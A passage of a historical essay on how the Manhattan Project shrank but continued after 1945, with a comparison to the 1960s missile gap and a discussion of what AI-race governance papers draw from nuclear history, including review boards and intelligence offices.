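| Oak Ridge | The thermal diffusion plant and the first-stage electromagnetic units, both in September 1945 | The gaseous diffusion plant, which gained a large extension in February 1946, and the second-stage electromagnetic units |
| Hanford | One of two chemical separation areas; from March 1946, one reactor idle and two at reduced power | All three reactors, until March 1946 |
| Los Alamos | Full-size explosive charges, after October 1945 | Plutonium cores, uranium metal and research on better bombs |

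The electromagnetic plant, known as Y-12, cut 10,000 workers in September 1945 and announced more than 5,000 further dismissals in January 1947, according to Y-12's own history. Bomb-making capacity did not fall in proportion, because the gaseous diffusion plant could now do the work of the units that Groves closed, and do it more efficiently. Y-12's *Nuclear testing continues* reports that Oak Ridge's output of uranium-235 kept rising in 1946. Builders also finished the last second-stage electromagnetic building on 30 November 1945, more than three months after the surrender.

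The Army reduced power at Hanford to make the reactors last. Long operation had made the graphite in them swell, which bent the tubes that held the uranium, and engineers feared losing all three reactors. Losing them would also have ended the supply of polonium, which was used in the implosion bomb's initiator. Polonium loses half its strength in 138 days, so after a year an initiator would have about a sixth of its original strength. Running the reactors at lower power meant less plutonium in 1946 but a better chance of having some later.

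The programme had about 44,000 people when the new Atomic Energy Commission took over in January 1947, about 38,000 of them working for contractors, according to Hewlett and Duncan's *Atomic Shield*, the official history of the following years. That was a little over a third of the wartime peak of June 1944, though part of the fall came before August 1945, as construction crews finished the plants. Wellerstein uses the project's own accounts to show that spending also dropped quickly after the autumn of 1945.

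### The scientists leave

Technical work at Los Alamos came "practically to a standstill" in the months after the war, according to *Manhattan District History*, the laboratory's official account (Truslow and Smith, 1961). Neither Oppenheimer nor any of the eight men who led the seven technical divisions had resigned when Germany surrendered. Oppenheimer gave up the directorship in October 1945. The division leaders, including Fermi, Bethe and Kistiakowsky, left between 1 November and 8 February 1946, when Robert Wilson became the last to go.

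Some left for higher salaries at universities and companies. Younger scientists wanted to finish their degrees, and soldiers wanted to get out of uniform. A severe water shortage that winter drove others away. Few of these reasons concerned the bomb's purpose. All had existed in some form before August, but until then the war had kept people at work. Bradbury, who replaced Oppenheimer, told senior staff on 1 October that "the argument of duty or patriotism" no longer applied.

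People at the laboratory also now discussed openly whether it should go on making weapons. One of its most senior members thought it should become a monument and any useful work should move elsewhere. Others wanted it to do only peaceful research. Bradbury sided with those who wanted to continue with weapons, but he favored a staff about a third as large, mainly because the mesa lacked housing for more civilians and their families.

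In his talk on 1 October, Bradbury gave a reason for continuing that did not depend on an enemy. He said the world knew that the United States had the bomb, but not how many bombs it had or how good they were. The government was about to seek international cooperation, and he thought weakening its bargaining power in the meantime would be "suicidal". He hoped that work on weapons would taper off, and suspected that nobody would ever use them. He also said that another test like Trinity "might even be FUN", and proposed more of them partly to give his scientists something interesting to do.

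Groves approved the general plan on 4 January 1946. He wrote to Bradbury that the wartime effort had been "to end the war", but that they should not count on bomb development stopping in the foreseeable future. He had put off long-range plans to avoid limiting the choices of whatever body Congress created. Congress had still not acted, so he decided to improve the housing and water supply at Los Alamos and keep the work there for at least several years, although this would partly commit his successors.

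Meanwhile the laboratory kept making cores. Its new plutonium works began operating about a month after the surrender, and its staff eventually processed the backlog of material from Hanford. The laboratory also continued dangerous experiments with bomb material. On 21 August 1945 Harry Daghlian received a fatal dose of radiation while bringing some of it close to critical mass, and Louis Slotin received a fatal dose in May 1946.

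But an implosion bomb also needs explosives, and the laboratory made its last full-size charge in October 1945. The water shortage stopped all explosive casting there in December, and a Navy plant in California took over making full-size charges only in the autumn of 1946. So many experienced people had left that the Army concluded Los Alamos had at least temporarily lost the ability to keep implosion bombs ready for war. As a stopgap, the Army turned to the simpler gun-type bomb, which wasted uranium.

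### Bikini

In July 1946 the armed forces exploded two Nagasaki-type bombs among target ships at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, one in the air and the other under water. The Navy wanted to know what the bombs would do to a fleet, a target the Military Policy Committee had considered in 1943, before the work at Los Alamos turned towards cities.

The tests cost Los Alamos about $1 million and took up an eighth of its staff's time. Scientists generally disliked the idea, and the laboratory had to offer extra pay to find enough people. Truslow and Smith thought the benefit to morale and technical knowledge was too great to estimate, and the laboratory, which lacked a clear purpose, may well have needed a definite job. But the tests also took away nearly everyone trained to assemble and check bombs. Officials would probably not have allowed this if they had expected a war with the Soviet Union that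 summer. The next American test did not take place until 1948.

### How many bombs there were

On 30 July 1945 Groves expected to produce three bombs in August, five in November and seven in December, according to *Bomb Production Schedule, July 30, 1945*. Even if output had stayed at three a month until November, the total would have reached 21 by the end of the year, including the two dropped on Japan.

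The official figures, which the government declassified decades later, list 2 bombs in stock for 1945, 9 for 1946 and 13 for 1947. The last two seem to be mid-year counts. Unofficial estimates for the end of each year are higher, at 6, 11 and 32. The count depends partly on what qualifies as a bomb, because the Army stored them as parts. In early 1947 it probably had parts for about seven, none of them assembled. By any of these counts, production fell far short of what Groves had planned during the war.

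### The Army Air Forces ask for 466

The Army Air Forces wanted far more bombs. On 15 September 1945 Major General Lauris Norstad sent Groves a study, reproduced in *Correspondence (“Top Secret”) of the Manhattan Engineer District, 1942-1946*, which called for at least 123 and ideally 466. Norstad's staff assumed that the United States and the Soviet Union would be the leading military powers for the next ten years, so they based the requirement on destroying the Soviet ability to wage war at the start of a conflict. Army intelligence had mapped 66 important Soviet cities by 30 August, three days before Japan signed the surrender.

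| Purpose | Minimum | Optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet cities | 39 bombs for 15 cities | 204 bombs for 66 cities |
| Enemy bases within range of the United States | 10 | 10 |
| Cutting off battlefields, for example at the Suez Canal | 10 | 10 |
| Bombs that must hit their targets | 59 | 224 |
| Bombs needed if 48 per cent do so | 123 | 466 |

For the minimum, the planners allowed three bombs each for ten cities, two each for four and one for the last. They expected 35 per cent of the bombs to be lost on the way and about three-quarters of the rest to land close enough to their targets. Multiplying 0.65 by 0.75 gives roughly the 48 per cent in the table.

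Groves replied on 26 September that the number was "excessive". He thought the planners had underestimated the area one bomb would wreck by at least half, and that a city did not have to be completely destroyed to be useless. Hiroshima, he wrote, "no longer exists as a city", although much of it lay outside the area of total destruction. He did not suggest another number, but if one successful bomb per city were enough, the planners' method would give a minimum of 73 bombs and an optimum of 179. He did not question the choice of the Soviet Union as the target.

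The study is good evidence that American officers had a new enemy in mind within weeks of the surrender, but weaker evidence that this enemy kept the project going. Norstad described it as a working paper, and according to the study, no one had approved a production programme. The air force also had an obvious interest in a large role for its bombers, and military planners have to prepare for the strongest possible opponent whether or not they expect to fight it. Stimson and Marshall had approved the plan to keep the main plants running before Groves received the study. By 1947 the government had, by its own figures, about a tenth of the study's minimum number of bombs.

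### Three predictions

The project shrank after Japan surrendered in August, although its plants, staff and contracts were all still there when the war ended. Groves closed two production units in September, the scientists dispersed, and the chemical company DuPont insisted on giving up Hanford. These cuts count against one explanation based on momentum, that a large programme cannot shrink, but not against another, that fear of blame had discouraged anyone from stopping before the bomb was finished. Officials who had feared a congressional investigation no longer needed to hurry once the bomb had worked in public, and they could close expensive plants without admitting failure.

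A weaker kind of momentum also survived the war. Groves renewed most of the operating contracts to mid-1947 and persuaded General Electric to replace DuPont, partly by agreeing to let it build and run a new government laboratory near its home plant. He did not want to leave his successors a programme in name only, and each step he took to avoid this made it harder for them to close the programme.

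Work at Los Alamos nearly stopped once Japan surrendered and there was no deadline, but the plants stayed open. If the war with Japan had been the only reason to continue, the whole project should have halted. The war had set the pace of the work, but those in charge had never intended to close the project when the fighting stopped, and Groves had already budgeted for postwar work in April 1945.

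If rivalry with the Soviet Union drove the project, the programme should have shrunk but continued after Japan surrendered, and this is closest to what happened. But this is weaker evidence than it seems, because much of the contraction was unplanned. Soldiers were demobilised, scientists left for universities, and the reactors were wearing out. There were also other reasons to keep a programme of some size. The MAUD Committee had argued in 1941 that no country would want to be without such a weapon, and Bradbury wanted it for bargaining.

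The dispute over civilian control made matters worse. Many of the project's scientists organised to defeat a bill backed by the War Department because they thought it would leave the military with too much power. Truman did not sign the Atomic Energy Act until 1 August 1946, and the new commission took over on 1 January 1947. For sixteen months Los Alamos had no settled policy, and people who might have stayed could not tell what they would be working on. The rival bills differed over who should run atomic energy, but neither would have ended the work.

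Officials who thought a Soviet bomb was close would probably have tried harder to keep the implosion bomb ready. Groves still believed a Soviet bomb was about twenty years away, which may be why he tolerated the decline. The large expansion came after the Berlin crisis of 1948, when the commission decided to add a third gaseous diffusion plant at Oak Ridge. In May 1949 the Joint Chiefs of Staff concluded that they needed far more bombs than the existing plants could make.

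## What does the case show about races that outlast their rival?

The Manhattan Project outlasted Germany, the rival that had justified its start, and then Japan, the enemy its bombs had helped to defeat. What happened around Germany's defeat suggests a sequence that other programmes might repeat:

1. Officials start a programme, or enlarge it, because they fear that a rival will get there first.
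2. They build plants, hire staff and stake their reputations on success.
3. Intelligence officers find that the rival is weaker than officials feared, but few people hear of it.
4. Nobody has the job of asking whether the country still needs the programme.
5. Officials rely on other purposes instead, and the work continues.

The Manhattan Project had purposes besides beating Germany to the bomb almost from the beginning. Bush valued the bomb as a decisive weapon in 1941, and the Military Policy Committee discussed a Japanese target eighteen months before Alsos reached Strasbourg. A programme that starts with two reasons will probably survive the loss of one. Continuing after the German threat disappeared therefore does not prove that anyone made a mistake, and a proper review in December 1944 might well have found that the war with Japan justified the cost. But nobody was checking whether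 the project was still justified, so officials might have continued much as they did even if that war had been nearly over.

One secret wartime project is weak evidence for a general pattern. The American missile build-up of the 1960s is a useful second case, because intelligence agencies discovered early on that the Soviet lead they feared did not exist.

### The missile gap

During the 1960 presidential campaign, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which can carry nuclear warheads between continents. This supposed lead was called the missile gap. Robert McNamara, who became secretary of defense in January 1961, recalled in WGBH's *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise* that the Air Force and the Central Intelligence Agency had made different estimates of the balance, though he did not understand this until later.

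In June 1961 the official estimate was that the Soviet Union had 50 to 100 long-range missile launchers ready to fire. A memo of 6 September, printed by the U.S. State Department, called that range "probably too high" and reported that figures within the intelligence agencies ran from "a few" to 125. Later that month the agencies cut the estimate to between 10 and 25. According to the U.S. State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), they had positively identified deployment sites for the first time and found that many suspected sites contained no such missiles. They concluded that Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few of their cumbersome first missiles while developing a better one.

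The Air Force's intelligence chief dissented. He put the Soviet force at about 50 launchers and expected about 250 by mid-1963, while the other agencies expected 75 to 125. The Air Force ran the American ICBM programme and stood to gain from a large Soviet threat, but that does not show he was insincere.

The main American missile was the Minuteman. In March 1961, six months before the new estimate, President John F. Kennedy announced three more squadrons of 50 Minutemen each in underground silos, according to testimony in *Missile Hearings 16 MAY 1961* (1961). He also dropped two planned squadrons of another missile, the Titan, and put off a mobile version of the Minuteman. The build-up continued after the September estimate. By the end of 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minutemen on alert, according to the National Park Service's *Backbone of the US Nuclear Arsenal*.

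One of several reasons officials built so many was that the Soviet Union, unlike Germany, was still in the race and might catch up. In September 1961 the agencies still believed that Soviet leaders wanted several hundred launchers as soon as practicable. In a later estimate, also printed by the U.S. State Department, they put the Soviet force at 205 to 235 launchers in mid-1964 and 250 to 350 a year later.

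In his "Mutual Deterrence" speech, McNamara (1967) gave uncertainty as the main reason for the size of the American arsenal. He said that officials in 1961 had no evidence that the Soviets meant to build as many missiles as they could, but built more American missiles in case they did. He conceded that with better information the United States would not have needed so large an arsenal. He also warned of an "action-reaction phenomenon", in which a heavy American defence against missiles would lead the Soviets to build more missiles to overcome it, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment* (1967). By the same logic, the Soviets may have built some of their missiles after 1961 in response to American ones.

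Politics mattered too. In December 1963 Kermit Gordon, the budget director, wrote in *Memorandum from Gordon to President Johnson, December 9* that there was growing recognition that "further additions serve no useful purpose". He suggested that Congress and the public might therefore now accept a slower build-up if President Lyndon Johnson strongly supported it, which implies that he thought they would not have accepted it earlier. He attached a table of the damage that Minuteman forces of different sizes could help inflict on the Soviet Union by mid-1969.

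| Minuteman missiles | Soviet deaths, expected case (millions) | Soviet industry destroyed, expected case | Soviet deaths, pessimistic case (millions) | Soviet industry destroyed, pessimistic case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 115 | 57% | 40 | 30% |
| 950 | 158 | 82% | 66 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 160 | 87% | 68 | 51% |
| 1,200 | 164 | 89% | 73 | 53% |
| 1,400 | 165 | 90% | 75 | 54% |

Expanding the Minuteman force by 47 per cent, from 950 missiles to 1,400, would have raised expected Soviet deaths by about 4 per cent. The deaths in the top row would presumably come from bombers and other missiles.

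The missile build-up fits most of the sequence, but knowledge of Soviet weakness was not confined to a small circle, since the CIA, the State Department, the armed services and several other agencies prepared the September estimate together. The build-up continued anyway, so a programme can outlast the fear behind it without much secrecy. Johnson also had an official, Gordon, whose job included asking what more missiles would achieve, and the force levelled off at 1,000 Minutemen instead of 1,400. One memo is not enough evidence that Gordon caused this, but nobody is known to have made a comparison like his for Roosevelt in December 1944.

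### What writers on AI have taken from nuclear history

Researchers who study how governments should handle artificial intelligence (AI) often draw on nuclear history. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that do so. Several cover the years between the discovery of fission and the Trinity test, and she found that their lessons are mostly about secrecy and international control. In one of these works, Zaidi and Dafoe studied the early plans for international control and argue that secrecy can severely damage deliberation within an organisation, a lesson that fits December 1944 well.

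Rotblat's story still appears in writing about the bomb. Girlando (2026) retells it in *The Bomb, the Hubris, and the Spectre* and argues that officials were clearly not going to close the project if Germany lost before the bomb was ready. This is probably right, but Girlando is careless with the details. He writes that Groves made his remark about subduing the Soviets to the project's leaders and that Rotblat immediately decided to quit. Rotblat recalled hearing the remark at a private dinner, and he stayed for about eight more months.

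Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, address more directly what a state should do if its rival is not building. They consider a race between the United States and China to develop artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks. They argue that if such a system would give its owner a decisive military advantage, as people who favour racing assume, then a race would bring a serious risk of war, of losing control of the system, and of a few people seizing power at home. Both states should therefore prefer that neither builds it. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma, because each side will hold back if it trusts the other to do the same.

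In Katzke and Futerman's example, each state gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 point if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 points and the other gets none. Let *q* be the probability that the rival holds back. Holding back is then worth 10*q* on average, and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + *q*. Holding back is better whenever *q* is above one-ninth, or about 11 per cent. This is why they think an agreement could work even if each side could check on the other only imperfectly.

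An American official who had read the Strasbourg papers would have put *q*, the chance that Germany was holding back, close to 1. Under the points in this example, he would have wanted to stop. But the officials of 1944 preferred having the only bomb to a world without one, because the bomb might defeat Japan. If the lone racer gets 12 points instead of 2, racing is worth 1 + 11*q*, which is more than the 10*q* from holding back, whatever the value of *q*.

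Katzke and Futerman rule out the possibility that a state would keep racing after its rival stopped. They assume that states mainly want to survive and that a race to superintelligence would endanger whoever won it. Few officials in 1944 thought that building the bomb would endanger the United States. If the leaders of an AI project were as confident that their work would not endanger their own country, proof that China had stopped might not change their plans.

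In another of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the United States thinks its system has a 10 per cent chance of escaping control, and that China has a 20 per cent chance of building one if America does not. It treats the two outcomes as equally bad, so it goes ahead. By the same reasoning, it should stop once its estimate for China falls below 10 per cent. Katzke and Futerman do not discuss who would revise that estimate or make sure the president heard about the change.

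In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) imagines the US government taking over the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match or exceed people in every kind of mental work. She notes that several Manhattan Project scientists later blamed a lack of caution on wrong estimates of German and Soviet progress. To avoid repeating this, she recommends an intelligence office separate from the developers, who might otherwise exaggerate China's progress to justify going faster.

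She also wants a civilian board of technical experts with legal power to halt the work. But the board would, as far as possible, judge only technical safety and leave relations with other countries to other officials. If the rival dropped out, the board would not take that into account, and the intelligence office, which would know, could not stop the project. Her list of crises to plan for includes China reaching AGI first, but not China giving up.

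Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, question whether China is racing at all. They warn that the United States could lose a race with China, provoke a war, or lose control of the AI it built, but they see little public sign that China is trying to reach superintelligence first. Much of the lobbying about a race comes from American technology companies, and they compare these companies to past groups that exaggerated foreign threats out of self-interest. They also fear that talk of a race could persuade China to join one.

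All three papers are mainly about mistaken fear and the dangers of racing, and do not examine why a project might continue after its leaders knew the fear was mistaken. Barnett and Scher (2025) come closer in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. They ask how a national AI project could recognise that its strategy was too dangerous, who would have authority to change it, and what incentives would make this possible when the people in charge might have to give up power. They are thinking of danger from the AI itself, but the leaders of a project whose rival had collapsed would face the same questions.

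### How AI differs

Hatz notes that critics of the nuclear analogy often point out that AI has uses throughout the economy. The wartime bomb had only one customer, the government, which could have ended the work by withdrawing its money. AI companies also sell to businesses and the public, so they would have reason to continue even if China stopped. Their persistence would be more likely than the bomb project's, but less puzzling. Government policy might also outlast the rival. Rendall and colleagues report that critics of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, cite the danger of losing ground to competitors. If that danger disappeared, any rules that officials had relaxed because of it could stay relaxed until someone reconsidered them.

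AI developers also have several rivals at once, including other companies in their own country. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries. If any one competitor dropped out, little would change for a company that is also racing others in its own country.

Much of the progress in AI is public. Alsos had to follow an army into Strasbourg to find out how far the Germans had got, while anyone can test an AI model that its developer has released. But some of the critics Hatz cites stress that AI work is hard to detect, and Rendall and colleagues describe current measures of AI capability as imprecise and often wrong. Outsiders may therefore know much more about a rival's current products than about what it is trying to build.

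The most important difference is that in the AI race the rival is still there. Rendall and colleagues say China and the United States are at the forefront of AI development. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, which set off talk of a "Sputnik moment" and a sudden fall in US technology shares. Hastings-Woodhouse cites later analysis suggesting that R1's performance was predictable from existing trends, and she thinks Western observers have tended to overestimate Chinese progress. But R1 was a working product, and Alsos found nothing comparable in Germany.

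Rendall and colleagues may still be right about China's aims, since a country can be strong in AI without trying to win a race to superintelligence. But nobody can dismiss China's abilities today as Goudsmit dismissed Germany's after Strasbourg. Evidence that China had dropped out would probably have to concern its intentions, which are harder to verify than the absence of a factory.

### Were officials right to continue in 1945?

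A defender of the decision to continue can answer that Germany was never the only possible rival. *The atomic bomb* (2026), a history of the weapon and its scientists, notes that the Soviet Union had its own weapons programme and used espionage by Fuchs and others. The Soviets tested a bomb in August 1949. If the United States had closed its plants in December 1944 and Stalin had carried on, he might eventually have had the world's only atomic bombs. No agreement prevented this, and American inspectors could not have visited Soviet laboratories. On this view, officials failed to review the project, but they would have found good reason to continue if they had.

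This is a good argument for keeping the ability to make bombs, but a weaker one for working as fast as the project did in 1945. Even Bush and Conant thought the Soviets were years from a bomb, so a delay of a few months would have made little difference in a race with Moscow.

The argument also assumes that the Soviets would have acted the same way whatever the Americans did. Stalin made the bomb an urgent priority only after Hiroshima, and the secrets Fuchs passed on existed only because the Americans had done the work. Girlando estimates that espionage saved the Soviets two years at most. Without an American bomb to fear or copy, they would probably have moved more slowly. They might still have built one, since they had capable physicists and knew that the Americans thought a bomb was possible.

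### What might have forced a review

When Roosevelt approved the production plants in December 1942, he could have set a condition that work would end if Germany turned out to have no serious bomb programme. Groves could have argued in December 1944 that this was still unproven, because Alsos had not found the Belgian uranium or reached Heisenberg's laboratory. He was not satisfied until April 1945, when the uranium bomb was less than four months away. A condition that required certainty would therefore have taken effect too late to save much money.

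A better condition would have required fresh approval from the president once a German bomb became unlikely. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a similar rule for AI safety, under which developers would have to make a case for continuing at set points, and work would stop unless the board accepted it. Under such a rule, when Groves brought Roosevelt his progress reports on 30 December 1944, he would also have needed to give a reason to continue. Roosevelt would almost certainly have accepted the war with Japan as the reason. But he would have had to say so, and his advisers could then have asked whether that war justified both kinds of bomb and a plan to attack without warning.

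Some AI companies already have rules that depend on a rival's progress. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that Anthropic's safety policy allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if a less cautious developer was overtaking it. A rule for the opposite case could require a company to slow down, or justify its speed again, when its competitors fell behind.

A condition also needs someone to apply it. The Military Policy Committee was a poor candidate, because Bush, its chairman, had promoted the bomb since 1941 and Groves was its executive officer. One of Hastings-Woodhouse's models for an AI board is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees American nuclear weapons plants. The president appoints its five members, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three can belong to one party. The Department of Energy must respond to the board's recommendations but can reject them.

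Even a purely advisory body, if it had been free to question the project's purpose, would have made Stimson explain in writing in December 1944 why the country still needed the bomb. A board that judged only technical safety would have had no reason to ask him. The advisory body's members would also have needed security clearance and access to the Strasbourg papers, and they would probably have heard the same argument about Japan that persuaded everyone else. They might have had more effect on the size of the programme, as Gordon may have had with the Minuteman. Hanford was the obvious part to question while Groves expected little from implosion.

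The simplest change would have been to share intelligence more widely. Groves controlled both the project and the reports on its rival, and almost four months passed between the capture of the Strasbourg papers and his letter to Bissell. A separate intelligence office could have told Roosevelt, Stimson and Marshall directly in December. Governments are better at passing on warnings than reassurance. Hastings-Woodhouse describes a system set up in 1959 that rushes news of urgent threats to the president and other senior officials, but an official with good news about a rival has no similar reason to hurry.

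Telling the scientists would have been riskier, because a leak could have shown Germany and Japan what the Allies were looking for. It might also have had little effect, since everyone at Los Alamos knew in May 1945 that Germany was beaten and almost nobody left. But in December 1944 the laboratory was not yet rushing towards a test, and Rotblat could have given his real reason for leaving. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a channel for staff to object anonymously and get an answer, which would have let Rotblat put the question to Groves without resigning.

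If a few of the people working on implosion had then left with him, they could have delayed the plutonium bomb beyond August. Their departure would have delayed the uranium bomb much less, because Los Alamos already had some confidence in its design and was mainly waiting for Oak Ridge to produce the uranium.
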